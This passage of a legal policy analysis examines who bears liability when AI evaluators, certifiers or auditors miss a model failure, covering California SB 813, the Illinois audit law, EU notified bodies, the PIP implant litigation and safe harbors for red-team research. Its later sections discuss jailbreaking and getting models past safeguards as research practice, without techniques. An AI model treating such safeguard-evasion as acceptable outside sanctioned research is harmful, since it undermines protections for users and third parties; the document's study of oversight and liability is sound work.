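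The presumption would have depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened, even though the developer's important decisions usually come earlier. A developer that released a model carelessly in January and obtained a certificate in March would have had the presumption for an attack in April, while a careful developer whose certificate expired the day before the attack would not.

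The table shows who would probably bear the hospital's $20 million loss under each version, assuming the defendants can pay and the hospital can prove the rest of its claim.

| What happened | March 2025 | May 2025 | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The certifier made an honest mistake and nobody was careless | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| The developer was careless and the hospital can prove it | Hospital | Developer | Developer |
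| The developer was careless but the hospital has no evidence | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Only the certifier was careless, and the hospital can prove it | Probably the hospital | Certifier, if it owed the hospital a duty of care | Certifier, if it owed the hospital a duty of care |

If nobody was careless, the hospital bears its own loss under every version. Negligence law treats other accidents the same way, but the result is harder to accept when a state-designated body had certified the model. The 2025 versions allowed the attorney general to revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused "a significant harm", even if nobody was careless. Revocation would have punished the certifier but not compensated the hospital.

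### The argument for trading protection for inspection

The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill. According to AI Frontiers, Fathom's model legislation grew out of an idea from the policy writer Dean Ball, who compares private oversight of AI to bank supervision. Legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and a rule written this year may be useless next year. Private experts could update their standards continuously, and developers would voluntarily submit to their oversight in exchange for legal protection. According to the 2025 bill's proposed findings, a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment, and the certifiers would insist on "heightened care".

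Developers would probably have wanted the certificate. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that certification could become a strategic asset as well as a compliance exercise, and suggested that they include it in their legal defense planning and insurance.

Whether the trade is a good one depends on how much harm certification prevents. Suppose it cuts the number of people seriously injured each year from ten to six. If half of the ten would have won compensation without certification, five would have gone uncompensated. Under the March version, all six would go uncompensated unless someone had injured them intentionally. Four fewer people would be injured, which is a large benefit, but one more would go uncompensated. Nobody knows whether certification would reduce injuries by close to this much, because no comparable system for frontier AI has been running long enough to measure.

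Fathom also had an interest in the outcome. It told the Judiciary Committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as certifiers.

### The objections

The Judiciary Committee's analysis argued that developers would do what the certificate required and then stop looking for danger. Companies using a certified model would have even less reason to look, because evidence that they knew about a problem might help prove intentional misconduct. The analysis also predicted that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for business. It pointed out that supervision was weak, because each certifier would audit its own independence and the attorney general could approve or reject a certifier's plan but not modify it.

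A coalition of three advocacy groups said that if a certified armed drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane, the drone's developer would owe the victims' families nothing, even if the attorney general had already started to revoke the certifier's designation.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, made a related argument in AI Frontiers. Ordinary liability gives a developer a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but a shield gives it a reason to take only the precautions that earn the shield. Suppose a monitoring system would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million in expected harm, but the certifier doesn't require it. A developer would buy the system if it expected to pay for the harm, but with a complete defense it would save $1 million by leaving the system out.

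This argument is very strong against the March version but much weaker against the May version's presumption of care. Under the May text, the hospital could have shown the judge that the developer knew about the monitoring system and refused to buy it, which is the kind of evidence that overcomes such a presumption. Weil's other objection, that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, applies to both versions.

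The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, thought the shield was unnecessary. It argued that courts can already consider whether a defendant followed a good industry standard, so a developer that met one could tell the jury. If the standard was poor, injured people shouldn't lose their claims because of it. The group seems right about the law, but its argument doesn't answer Fathom's practical point that a developer may not pay for an inspection that only gives it an argument to make to a jury.

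Industry groups also opposed the bill, despite the protection it offered their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were not clearly defined, and TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred to build on established international standards bodies.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, as Chapter 179 of 2026, after votes of 67–6 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate. AI Frontiers had reported in July that the bill had failed, but only its liability shield had failed, and the bill was still moving through the Assembly.

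The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how evaluators apply for IVO status, which ones qualify, and when to suspend them or end their designation. It sets no date for designating the first IVO. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

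An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no earlier than 12 months after its designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes to its funding, governance or application. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require IVOs to report what they found in any particular model.

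CalMatters reproduces two short provisions on liability. Under the first, the law doesn't create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", so an IVO that skipped a step in an official testing standard would not automatically owe the hospital anything. But a jury could still treat the skipped step as evidence of carelessness, and this could become the law's most important effect on evaluators. No such standard exists today. If the agency's working groups agree on one, an evaluator's defense would be much stronger if it followed the standard and much weaker if it ignored it.

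The second provision concerns lawsuits over harm from someone's development, modification or use of AI. In these lawsuits, the fact that someone performed an audit under an official standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can show the jury that it paid for a proper audit, and the hospital can show that the audit report warned about the problem, but neither fact automatically decides the case. The provision addresses suits against developers and users. It doesn't protect an IVO from a claim over a missed failure or give the hospital a new claim against the IVO.

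The law defines a "covered AI audit" as a review of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Anthropic, however, supported the bill because IVOs could technically assess the models themselves and "check the homework" of developers. It's unclear whether such an assessment, such as a month spent trying to make a model hack a server, is an "audit" under the liability provision. A judge would probably let the jury hear about the testing either way.

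The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that voluntary audits might become "a de facto expectation". It may be right, because although the law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, a lawyer for the hospital could ask the jury why this developer didn't when its competitors did. With the shield gone, this pressure and the hope of winning customers' trust are the main reasons for a developer to volunteer for an audit.

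An IVO that misses a failure is at less risk of losing its designation in California than under the FRONTIER Act. The California agency must consider misrepresentations, conflicts, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. The rule no longer includes the 2025 ground for revocation, that a certified model caused significant harm. An honest and careful IVO could probably keep its designation after a miss, while one that had tested carelessly could lose it, a distinction the federal bill does not make.

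### The missing register of auditors

Under the June and July 2026 versions of SB 813, no part of the bill would take effect unless AB 1405 also became law. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had started as a way for people to report misconduct by AI auditors, and she planned to turn it into a public register of auditors. It was then on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where California legislators hold expensive bills until they decide which ones to advance.

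In August, legislators removed that condition from SB 813. They also dropped a planned seven-member standards commission, which the Assembly Appropriations Committee had expected to cost tens of millions of dollars. The version Newsom signed has no register for auditors who aren't IVOs, so those auditors will have no designation to lose under that law.

The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups opposed AB 1405 in a letter. They wanted AI auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences for their misconduct, negligence", much as other professionals do, but said that virtually no AI auditors existed. Developers who rely on an auditor have an interest in being able to blame it. But it will be difficult to build a profession that barely exists while exposing it to claims for losses far larger than its fees.

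### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut's law is the closest surviving match to the 2025 versions of SB 813. According to AI Frontiers, it creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not shield it completely. The pilot could provide the first real evidence on whether developers will accept inspection in exchange for partial protection. Virginia has only told a state commission to study IVOs, so its law does not change who pays for a missed failure.

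### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois took the opposite approach to Fathom's and made the audit compulsory. The Senate passed the Act 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one.

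The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, unless Congress blocks it by passing the FRONTIER Act. It applies to developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer that meets both conditions later has 90 days before the requirement applies. The table summarizes the rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

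| Subject | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Standard of work | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Competence | Demonstrated ability, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
| Conflicts | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; payment can't depend on the results |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
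| Report | Whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations and advice on correcting them, internal controls, methods, staff and conflicts of interest |
| Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

An accounting firm could meet the competence rule by hiring a few specialists, and that may be the only way to find enough auditors by 2028. The standard of work would give a jury little more guidance than it has in any other negligence case, because AI auditing lacks the generally accepted standards that financial auditing has.

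The access rule covers "materials" and doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct testing of models. The developer may require the auditor to read documents at the developer's offices and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could hurt an auditor that is later sued, because working papers are usually an auditor's best evidence that it was careful. Without them, the auditor may struggle to prove what it saw. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but the Act doesn't require anyone to preserve the auditor's notes.

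### Who pays when an Illinois audit misses something

The Act's main penalties fall on large developers. A developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it skips the audit, fails to report a serious incident, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. For the smallest developer covered, with annual revenue just over $500 million, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2% of that revenue.

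Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the money goes into a state fund. The Act creates no right for injured people to sue over a violation, so the hospital couldn't collect any of the penalties.

The auditor faces no penalty under the Act, even if it lies. The ban on misleading statements applies to developers, and Illinois doesn't license AI auditors, so it has no license to revoke. If the attorney general showed that the auditor was incompetent or had a forbidden financial interest, the audit might not meet the Act's requirement. The developer could then owe up to $1 million and would have to rely on its contract with the auditor to recover the money.

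California legislators had tried to close this gap two years earlier with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required annual audits of developers of the most powerful models, prohibited auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports, and allowed the attorney general to seek civil penalties from those who did. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, also included annual audits, but legislators removed them before it passed.

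The Illinois Act doesn't give auditors immunity either, and Section 30 preserves duties and remedies under other laws. The hospital could therefore sue the auditor for negligence, but it would face the usual difficulties of such a claim and some new ones created by the Act.

One difficulty is that the audit is annual and a developer doesn't have to wait for it before releasing a model. Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2028, an attacker uses it against the hospital in June, and the auditor delivers a careless report in November. The report can't have caused the attack. If the attack comes in January 2029 instead, the hospital can argue that an accurate report would have led the developer to fix or withdraw the model in time.

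Another difficulty is that the auditor checks whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act, which includes following its own framework for catastrophic risks, but doesn't undertake to search the model for dangerous abilities. By the reasoning in *Dekens*, the case about asbestos in appliances, the auditor would have a strong defense if it had never looked for the hacking ability. The hospital would have a stronger case if the developer had promised in its framework to run a cyberattack test before every release but skipped it, and the auditor had reported full compliance without asking for the results.

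The auditor may also have to check the developer's statements about catastrophic risk. Section 10 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about such risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so an audit of compliance with the whole section should cover them. If the developer had announced that its model couldn't help with serious cyberattacks, the auditor would arguably have to check whether the developer had good grounds for the claim. An auditor that wants to avoid this responsibility should state in its report exactly which public claims it examined.

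The Act may help the hospital more in its case against the developer. Illinois courts can treat a violation of a safety law as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit. The developer would argue that the legislature had ruled out private lawsuits over violations, and the hospital would cite Section 30 in response. If the hospital won that argument, an audit report listing the developer's deviations would be valuable evidence.

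Accounting firms may have an advantage over other auditors in Illinois. A separate state law generally protects licensed public accountants from negligence claims by people who aren't their clients, unless the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence the person suing. The law doesn't protect accountants from fraud claims. Nobody has tested whether it covers audits of AI safety practices, but an accounting firm would argue that it does. A specialist nonprofit without an accounting license couldn't make that argument for the same work.

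## European rules for certifiers and external evaluators

The European Union has two systems for outside checks on AI. Notified bodies certify certain high-risk products before sale and must carry liability insurance. External evaluators test the most capable general-purpose models under a voluntary code of practice, which does not require insurance. Neither group has immunity, so someone harmed by a missed failure can try to sue under a member state's national law. The closest precedent is a long series of lawsuits over French breast implants.

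### Which AI systems need a notified body

Most high-risk AI systems don't need an outside assessor under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act groups these systems by use, and *Article 43* sets out who must assess each group.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | A notified body, unless the developer has fully applied official standards and chooses to assess itself | December 2, 2027 |
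| Systems for hiring, education, migration and other listed uses | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

The rules for biometrics and the other listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. In the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council cited delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national systems for assessing products.

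If neither the standards nor substitute specifications from the Commission are ready in December 2027, every developer of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, though the basic division seems to remain. One change removed machinery from the last group, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

A general-purpose chatbot doesn't need to be assessed by a notified body just because it is powerful. A notified body would probably never have assessed the model used against the hospital, but it probably would have assessed AI software that helps the hospital's doctors read scans.

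### What the notified body checks

A notified body works mainly from documents. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the developer's quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) and the technical documentation for the AI system. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and test data. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model's parameters only after all other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. A notified body could therefore certify a face recognition system without running it if the documents are convincing.

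The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", remains responsible after certification. It must maintain the approved quality system, let auditors into its premises and tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. It also signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for meeting the Act's requirements. This makes sense because the developer controls the product every day and the notified body visits only periodically.

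*Article 31* of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to hold "appropriate liability insurance", unless its member state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. The article sets no minimum sum. The insurance pays only if the notified body is liable to someone, and the Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation from the notified body. The article also bars notified bodies from consulting work that might compromise their independence.

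### The breast implant fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required it to use a notified body, and it hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the design of the implants, which specified an approved brand of gel. But PIP had been filling many of its implants with a different silicone since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

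TÜV Rheinland carried out eight inspections between 1998 and 2008, and announced every one in advance. Before each visit, PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid all traces of the industrial silicone, according to *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV Rheinland never physically inspected the implants or audited PIP's business records, though French judges later found that its auditors had at least checked the purchasing department.

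French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its insurance covered only harm in France, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that this limit was not unlawful discrimination (Neumann, *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*). The reinsurance company Gen Re estimated that there were more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide. Many of them sued TÜV Rheinland, which was still solvent.

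### How the courts divided

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000. The German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do under the medical devices law of the time.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a product might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensating patients to national law. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen call this split between a duty to protect patients and a right to sue "somewhat artificial".

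The notified body's duty to carry insurance also did not give patients a right to compensation. The AI Act's insurance rule is just as brief, so it probably doesn't create one either.

Schmitt lost in June 2017. The Bundesgerichtshof found no evidence in her case that TÜV Rheinland knew, or should have known, about the fraud before her operation.

The same court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled more favourably for patients in 2020. A health insurer had sued TÜV Rheinland to recover €50,287.15 spent on operations for 26 women. The court ruled that patients had no claim under the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, because PIP had signed it to get its product onto the market. But they could have a claim outside the contract, because the rules on notified bodies were meant to protect them. The court sent the case back to a lower court to consider whether TÜV Rheinland had broken those rules.

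French courts disagreed with one another for a decade.

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV Rheinland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable; about €3,000 in interim damages for each claimant |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable, in a new case with more than 20,000 claimants |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 ruling |
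| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not liable |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable, in the case with more than 20,000 claimants |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but rejected many of the claims |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the finding of carelessness but partly overturned the February 2021 ruling |

After the 2018 ruling, the first case came back to the Cour d'appel de Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The court found against TÜV Rheinland, and the company's lawyer complained that the decision contradicted both the EU court and the Versailles judges, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

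The most important evidence in 2023 was PIP's record of buying the approved brand of gel. Its purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none while making about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain that gel. The auditors admitted that they had checked the purchasing department. The Cour de cassation held that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch between purchases and production at an audit in November 2004, and that it was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit.

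French and German judges applied the same EU ruling, so their different results had a lot to do with evidence. The French courts had purchasing figures from a criminal investigation, while Schmitt had not shown any warning sign that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed.

The Cour de cassation objected to one part of the February 2021 ruling. The appeal judges had blamed TÜV Rheinland for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud had started. A woman who received her implants in 2003 can't easily blame an auditor for missing something in November 2004. The court sent the case to Lyon for another hearing. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the judges had definitively confirmed the certifier's liability. TÜV Rheinland instead stressed the parts the court had overturned in its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), and pointed out that criminal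 courts had found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. The two accounts are compatible, because a certifier can be careless even if the manufacturer deceived it.

By the same reasoning, a notified body under the AI Act wouldn't have to assume that a developer is lying, but it couldn't ignore inconsistent figures. Suppose a developer reports testing its face recognition system on 50,000 people, but the data it gives the notified body covers only 5,000. If the body certified the system without asking why, it would be in roughly TÜV Rheinland's position. Annex VII doesn't require surprise visits, although EU law has required them for many medical devices since 2021.

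### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that do can show they comply with the AI Act by following it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

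The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer doesn't need an external evaluator if its model is at least as safe as one that has already met the Code's conditions. It can also go ahead without an evaluator if it can't find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

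Soder and Oueslati (2025) recommended something close to this in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* while the Code was being drafted. They also wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators. The Code doesn't include one, so developers choose their own evaluators. An evaluator must have expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. It can't depend on the developer financially or operationally. The developer must explain its choice to the AI Office.

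Evaluators must get "adequate" access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, access can include the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most tests, far longer than the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

The Code defines "appropriate" measures as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these, in order, to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. If they are right, a developer could offer only black-box access and still say that it followed best practice. If the evaluator then missed a failure, it would say that it couldn't have found the problem with black-box access, and the hospital might struggle to prove that either the developer or the evaluator was careless.

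Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions such as following the developer's disclosure procedure and not deliberately misusing confidential user data. The developer normally can't block publication for more than 30 business days. But this promise appears in the rules on monitoring models after release, so an evaluator hired for tests before release would be wise to put the same protection in its contract.

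The Code has no rule on who pays when an external evaluator misses a failure. It doesn't limit evaluators' liability, give injured people a claim against them or require them to carry insurance. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can't fine the evaluator under those rules, and the developer's fine doesn't compensate anyone.

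National law would determine whether the hospital could recover its losses from the evaluator. In France, anyone whose fault causes harm can be liable for it, even if the harm is purely financial. The Aix judges had ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate distributors of the implants as well as patients. In Germany, purely financial losses are harder to recover unless the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant. Notified bodies have duties under such a law, but an evaluator working under a voluntary code probably doesn't.

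A hospital choosing which model to buy might have a better claim in Germany. The Bundesgerichtshof noted that people outside a contract for an expert report can sometimes claim under it if the client ordered the report to win their trust. A developer that commissions an evaluation to show to customers is in a similar position to that client.

### Strict liability for the developer

A new EU law will soon give some injured people someone easier to sue than the evaluator. The Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces a law from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet.

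The manufacturer's liability is strict, so the family of the patient who died would have to prove only that the model was defective and that the defect caused the death. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses.

It's uncertain whether a model is defective just because it helped a criminal. The developer might compare it to a kitchen knife, while the family would point to its failed safeguards. If the family proved a defect, the developer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker.

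A clean report from an evaluator wouldn't protect the developer either. The developer has a defense if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defense. One evaluator's failure to find the defect doesn't prove that no one could have. If a careful evaluator could have found it, the defense fails and the developer pays for the resulting damage.

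The directive doesn't make evaluators and notified bodies strictly liable, so the family would still have to prove that they were careless. This makes suing them less attractive. Suppose the family's loss is €1 million and it has a 60% chance of proving that a defect caused the death. If it also had to prove that the developer was careless, its chance might fall to 30%. Suppose its chance of winning against the evaluator is 20%, suing the evaluator costs an extra €100,000, and the two claims succeed or fail independently. The family can be compensated only once, so the second claim is useful only if the first fails.

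| Developer's liability | Chance that the claim against the developer fails | Average gain from also suing the evaluator | Gain after the extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only if careless | 70% | €140,000 | €40,000 |
| Strict | 40% | €80,000 | –€20,000 |
| Strict, but the developer is bankrupt and uninsured | Recovers nothing | €200,000 | €100,000 |

The breast implant case resembles the last row of the table. The 1985 law already made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but this helped victims little because the manufacturer was bankrupt and had limited insurance. Strict liability therefore protects evaluators best when the developer is rich. But strict liability also gives the developer a stronger reason to recover what it pays victims from the evaluator, and whether it can may depend on their contract.

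The directive helps the hospital much less, because only individuals can claim under it and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. The hospital would still have to prove negligence to recover its $20 million from either the developer or the evaluator.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals. In fault-based claims, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

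## Safe harbors for testing and harm caused by tests

An evaluator can get into legal trouble even if it doesn't miss a failure. Many tests break the developer's terms of use, and a test that goes wrong can damage third parties' computers. A testing safe harbor mainly protects good-faith evaluators from the developer. It doesn't compensate third parties for damage, and it doesn't affect the hospital's claim over a missed failure.

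### The legal risks of testing

An evaluator under contract has the developer's permission to attack its model. Researchers who test released products usually have only an ordinary account. The terms of service for these accounts commonly forbid "jailbreaking", or getting a model past its safeguards, which is much of what a red-teamer does.

The most likely penalty for a tester is losing their account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but one case was already public. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist's account without explanation after the artist reported that the generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney also warned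 in its terms that if a user knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

Two American laws could let a developer sue a red-teamer who breaks its rules. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorization or goes beyond the access it allowed. A developer could argue that using the model in a forbidden way does this, though Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the law is complicated for attacks on AI models. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and a developer might argue that its safeguards are such a lock.

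Some violations of either law are also crimes. The US Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the hacking law for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop a private company from suing. It covers only security research, so someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm can't be sure of its protection. In some places, it is illegal to generate certain images, whatever the reason.

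Lawsuits against AI researchers seem to have been feared but uncommon. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite involved older kinds of security research. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, however, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

Fear may still change what researchers do. Some chose milder attacks or studied text when images would have been more revealing, and others shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. All of them had gone ahead with their research, so the evidence doesn't show how many people never started.

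### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. Under one, the legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research within its rules. The developer also treats the research as authorized under the hacking law, gives up claims under Section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work.

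In return, the researcher must test only the systems the developer has listed, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The researcher must not disrupt systems or destroy data. If a test exposes other people's data, the researcher must stop, report the exposure immediately, and delete any copies.

A court may have to decide afterwards whether a researcher met these conditions. Longpre and colleagues considered it essential that developers not have "sole discretion" over who had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. A safe harbor gives researchers little protection if the company that offered it can decide, after reading an embarrassing report, that it doesn't apply.

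The technical safe harbor protects the researcher's account. A legal promise doesn't stop an automated system from closing the account of someone who keeps asking about nerve agents, and the developer can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. One solution is for universities or nonprofits to approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Another is to let suspended researchers appeal to an independent reviewer. Longpre and colleagues admit that approving researchers in advance would fail if developers chose only a few friendly partners.

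Longpre and colleagues surveyed seven developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta offered some protection or rewards for people who reported traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, but most of this did not extend to jailbreaks or other harmful behavior by the model. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement decisions, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some academic safety research.

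### What developers have promised since

By February 2025 protection for researchers had improved a little. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protection, but it named three partial exceptions. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers disclosed the results properly, though it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI covered "model issues research" and some academic work. Anthropic had begun paying for new jailbreaks that worked across dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Klyman and colleagues wanted legislators to require safe harbors if companies didn't adopt them voluntarily.

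Researchers also lacked an agreed way to report the flaws they found. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind explained that software testers have rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when. His own process for AI flaws was little more than writing a paper and posting it online. When hundreds of companies have built products on the same faulty model, it isn't obvious whom to tell. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure, a system that would adapt the software rules to AI and include a process for settling disputes.

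Such a system could also affect who is responsible for a missed failure. If in March a researcher sends the developer a dated report about a hacking ability, and in June an attacker uses that ability against the hospital, the developer can't credibly blame an evaluator for failing to find it.

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, announced a standard set of promises that organizations can make to people who test their AI systems. HackerOne (2026) described the promises as clear authorization and legal protection for good-faith testing. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne meant to give people who study AI safety and unintended behavior the kind of protection that the Justice Department's policy gives security researchers. The promises protect a researcher only against organizations that adopt them.

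Other policies are narrower. IBM (2025) protects only security research "designed to avoid any harm to individuals, the public, and IBM". On its page for outside reports, OpenAI asks for "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", which doesn't obviously include a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice have made a broader promise to independent evaluators, under the conditions described earlier.

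### Protection for testing is not protection for missing something

Suppose that a researcher spends a month trying to make a chatbot help with hacking, fails, and publishes that result. Six weeks later, a criminal succeeds and attacks the hospital. A safe harbor prevents the developer from suing the researcher over a month of forbidden questions. It has no bearing on whether the researcher was careless, or on whether the hospital can sue. (The hospital would have a weak case anyway, because a volunteer who publishes a result hasn't undertaken to protect it.)

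The table applies the promise that Longpre and colleagues drafted to the claims an evaluator might face.

| Claim against the evaluator | Effect of the developer's promise |
| --- | --- |
| The developer sues because the evaluator broke its terms | Prevents the claim if the evaluator kept to the conditions |
| The developer sues because the report was wrong | May prevent it, since the promise covers "any legal action" |
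| The hospital sues because the evaluator missed a failure | None |
| Another company sues because the test damaged its systems | None, but the developer will make known that the research was in good faith |
| A prosecutor brings charges | Doesn't prevent them, though permission to use the developer's own computers may be a defense |

Verifier immunity in the FRONTIER Act is almost the reverse of a safe harbor for testing. It would bar some injured people's claims over a missed failure, but it would not give independent researchers permission to test anything. When both are called "safe harbors", a legislator could easily confuse them when voting.

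### A safe harbor without a liability gap

Brundage and colleagues come close to mixing the two. They worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers and may face liability out of proportion to their fees, will turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most useful. Their example is a developer that sues an auditor because an honest but unfavorable report hurt the developer's sales or share price.

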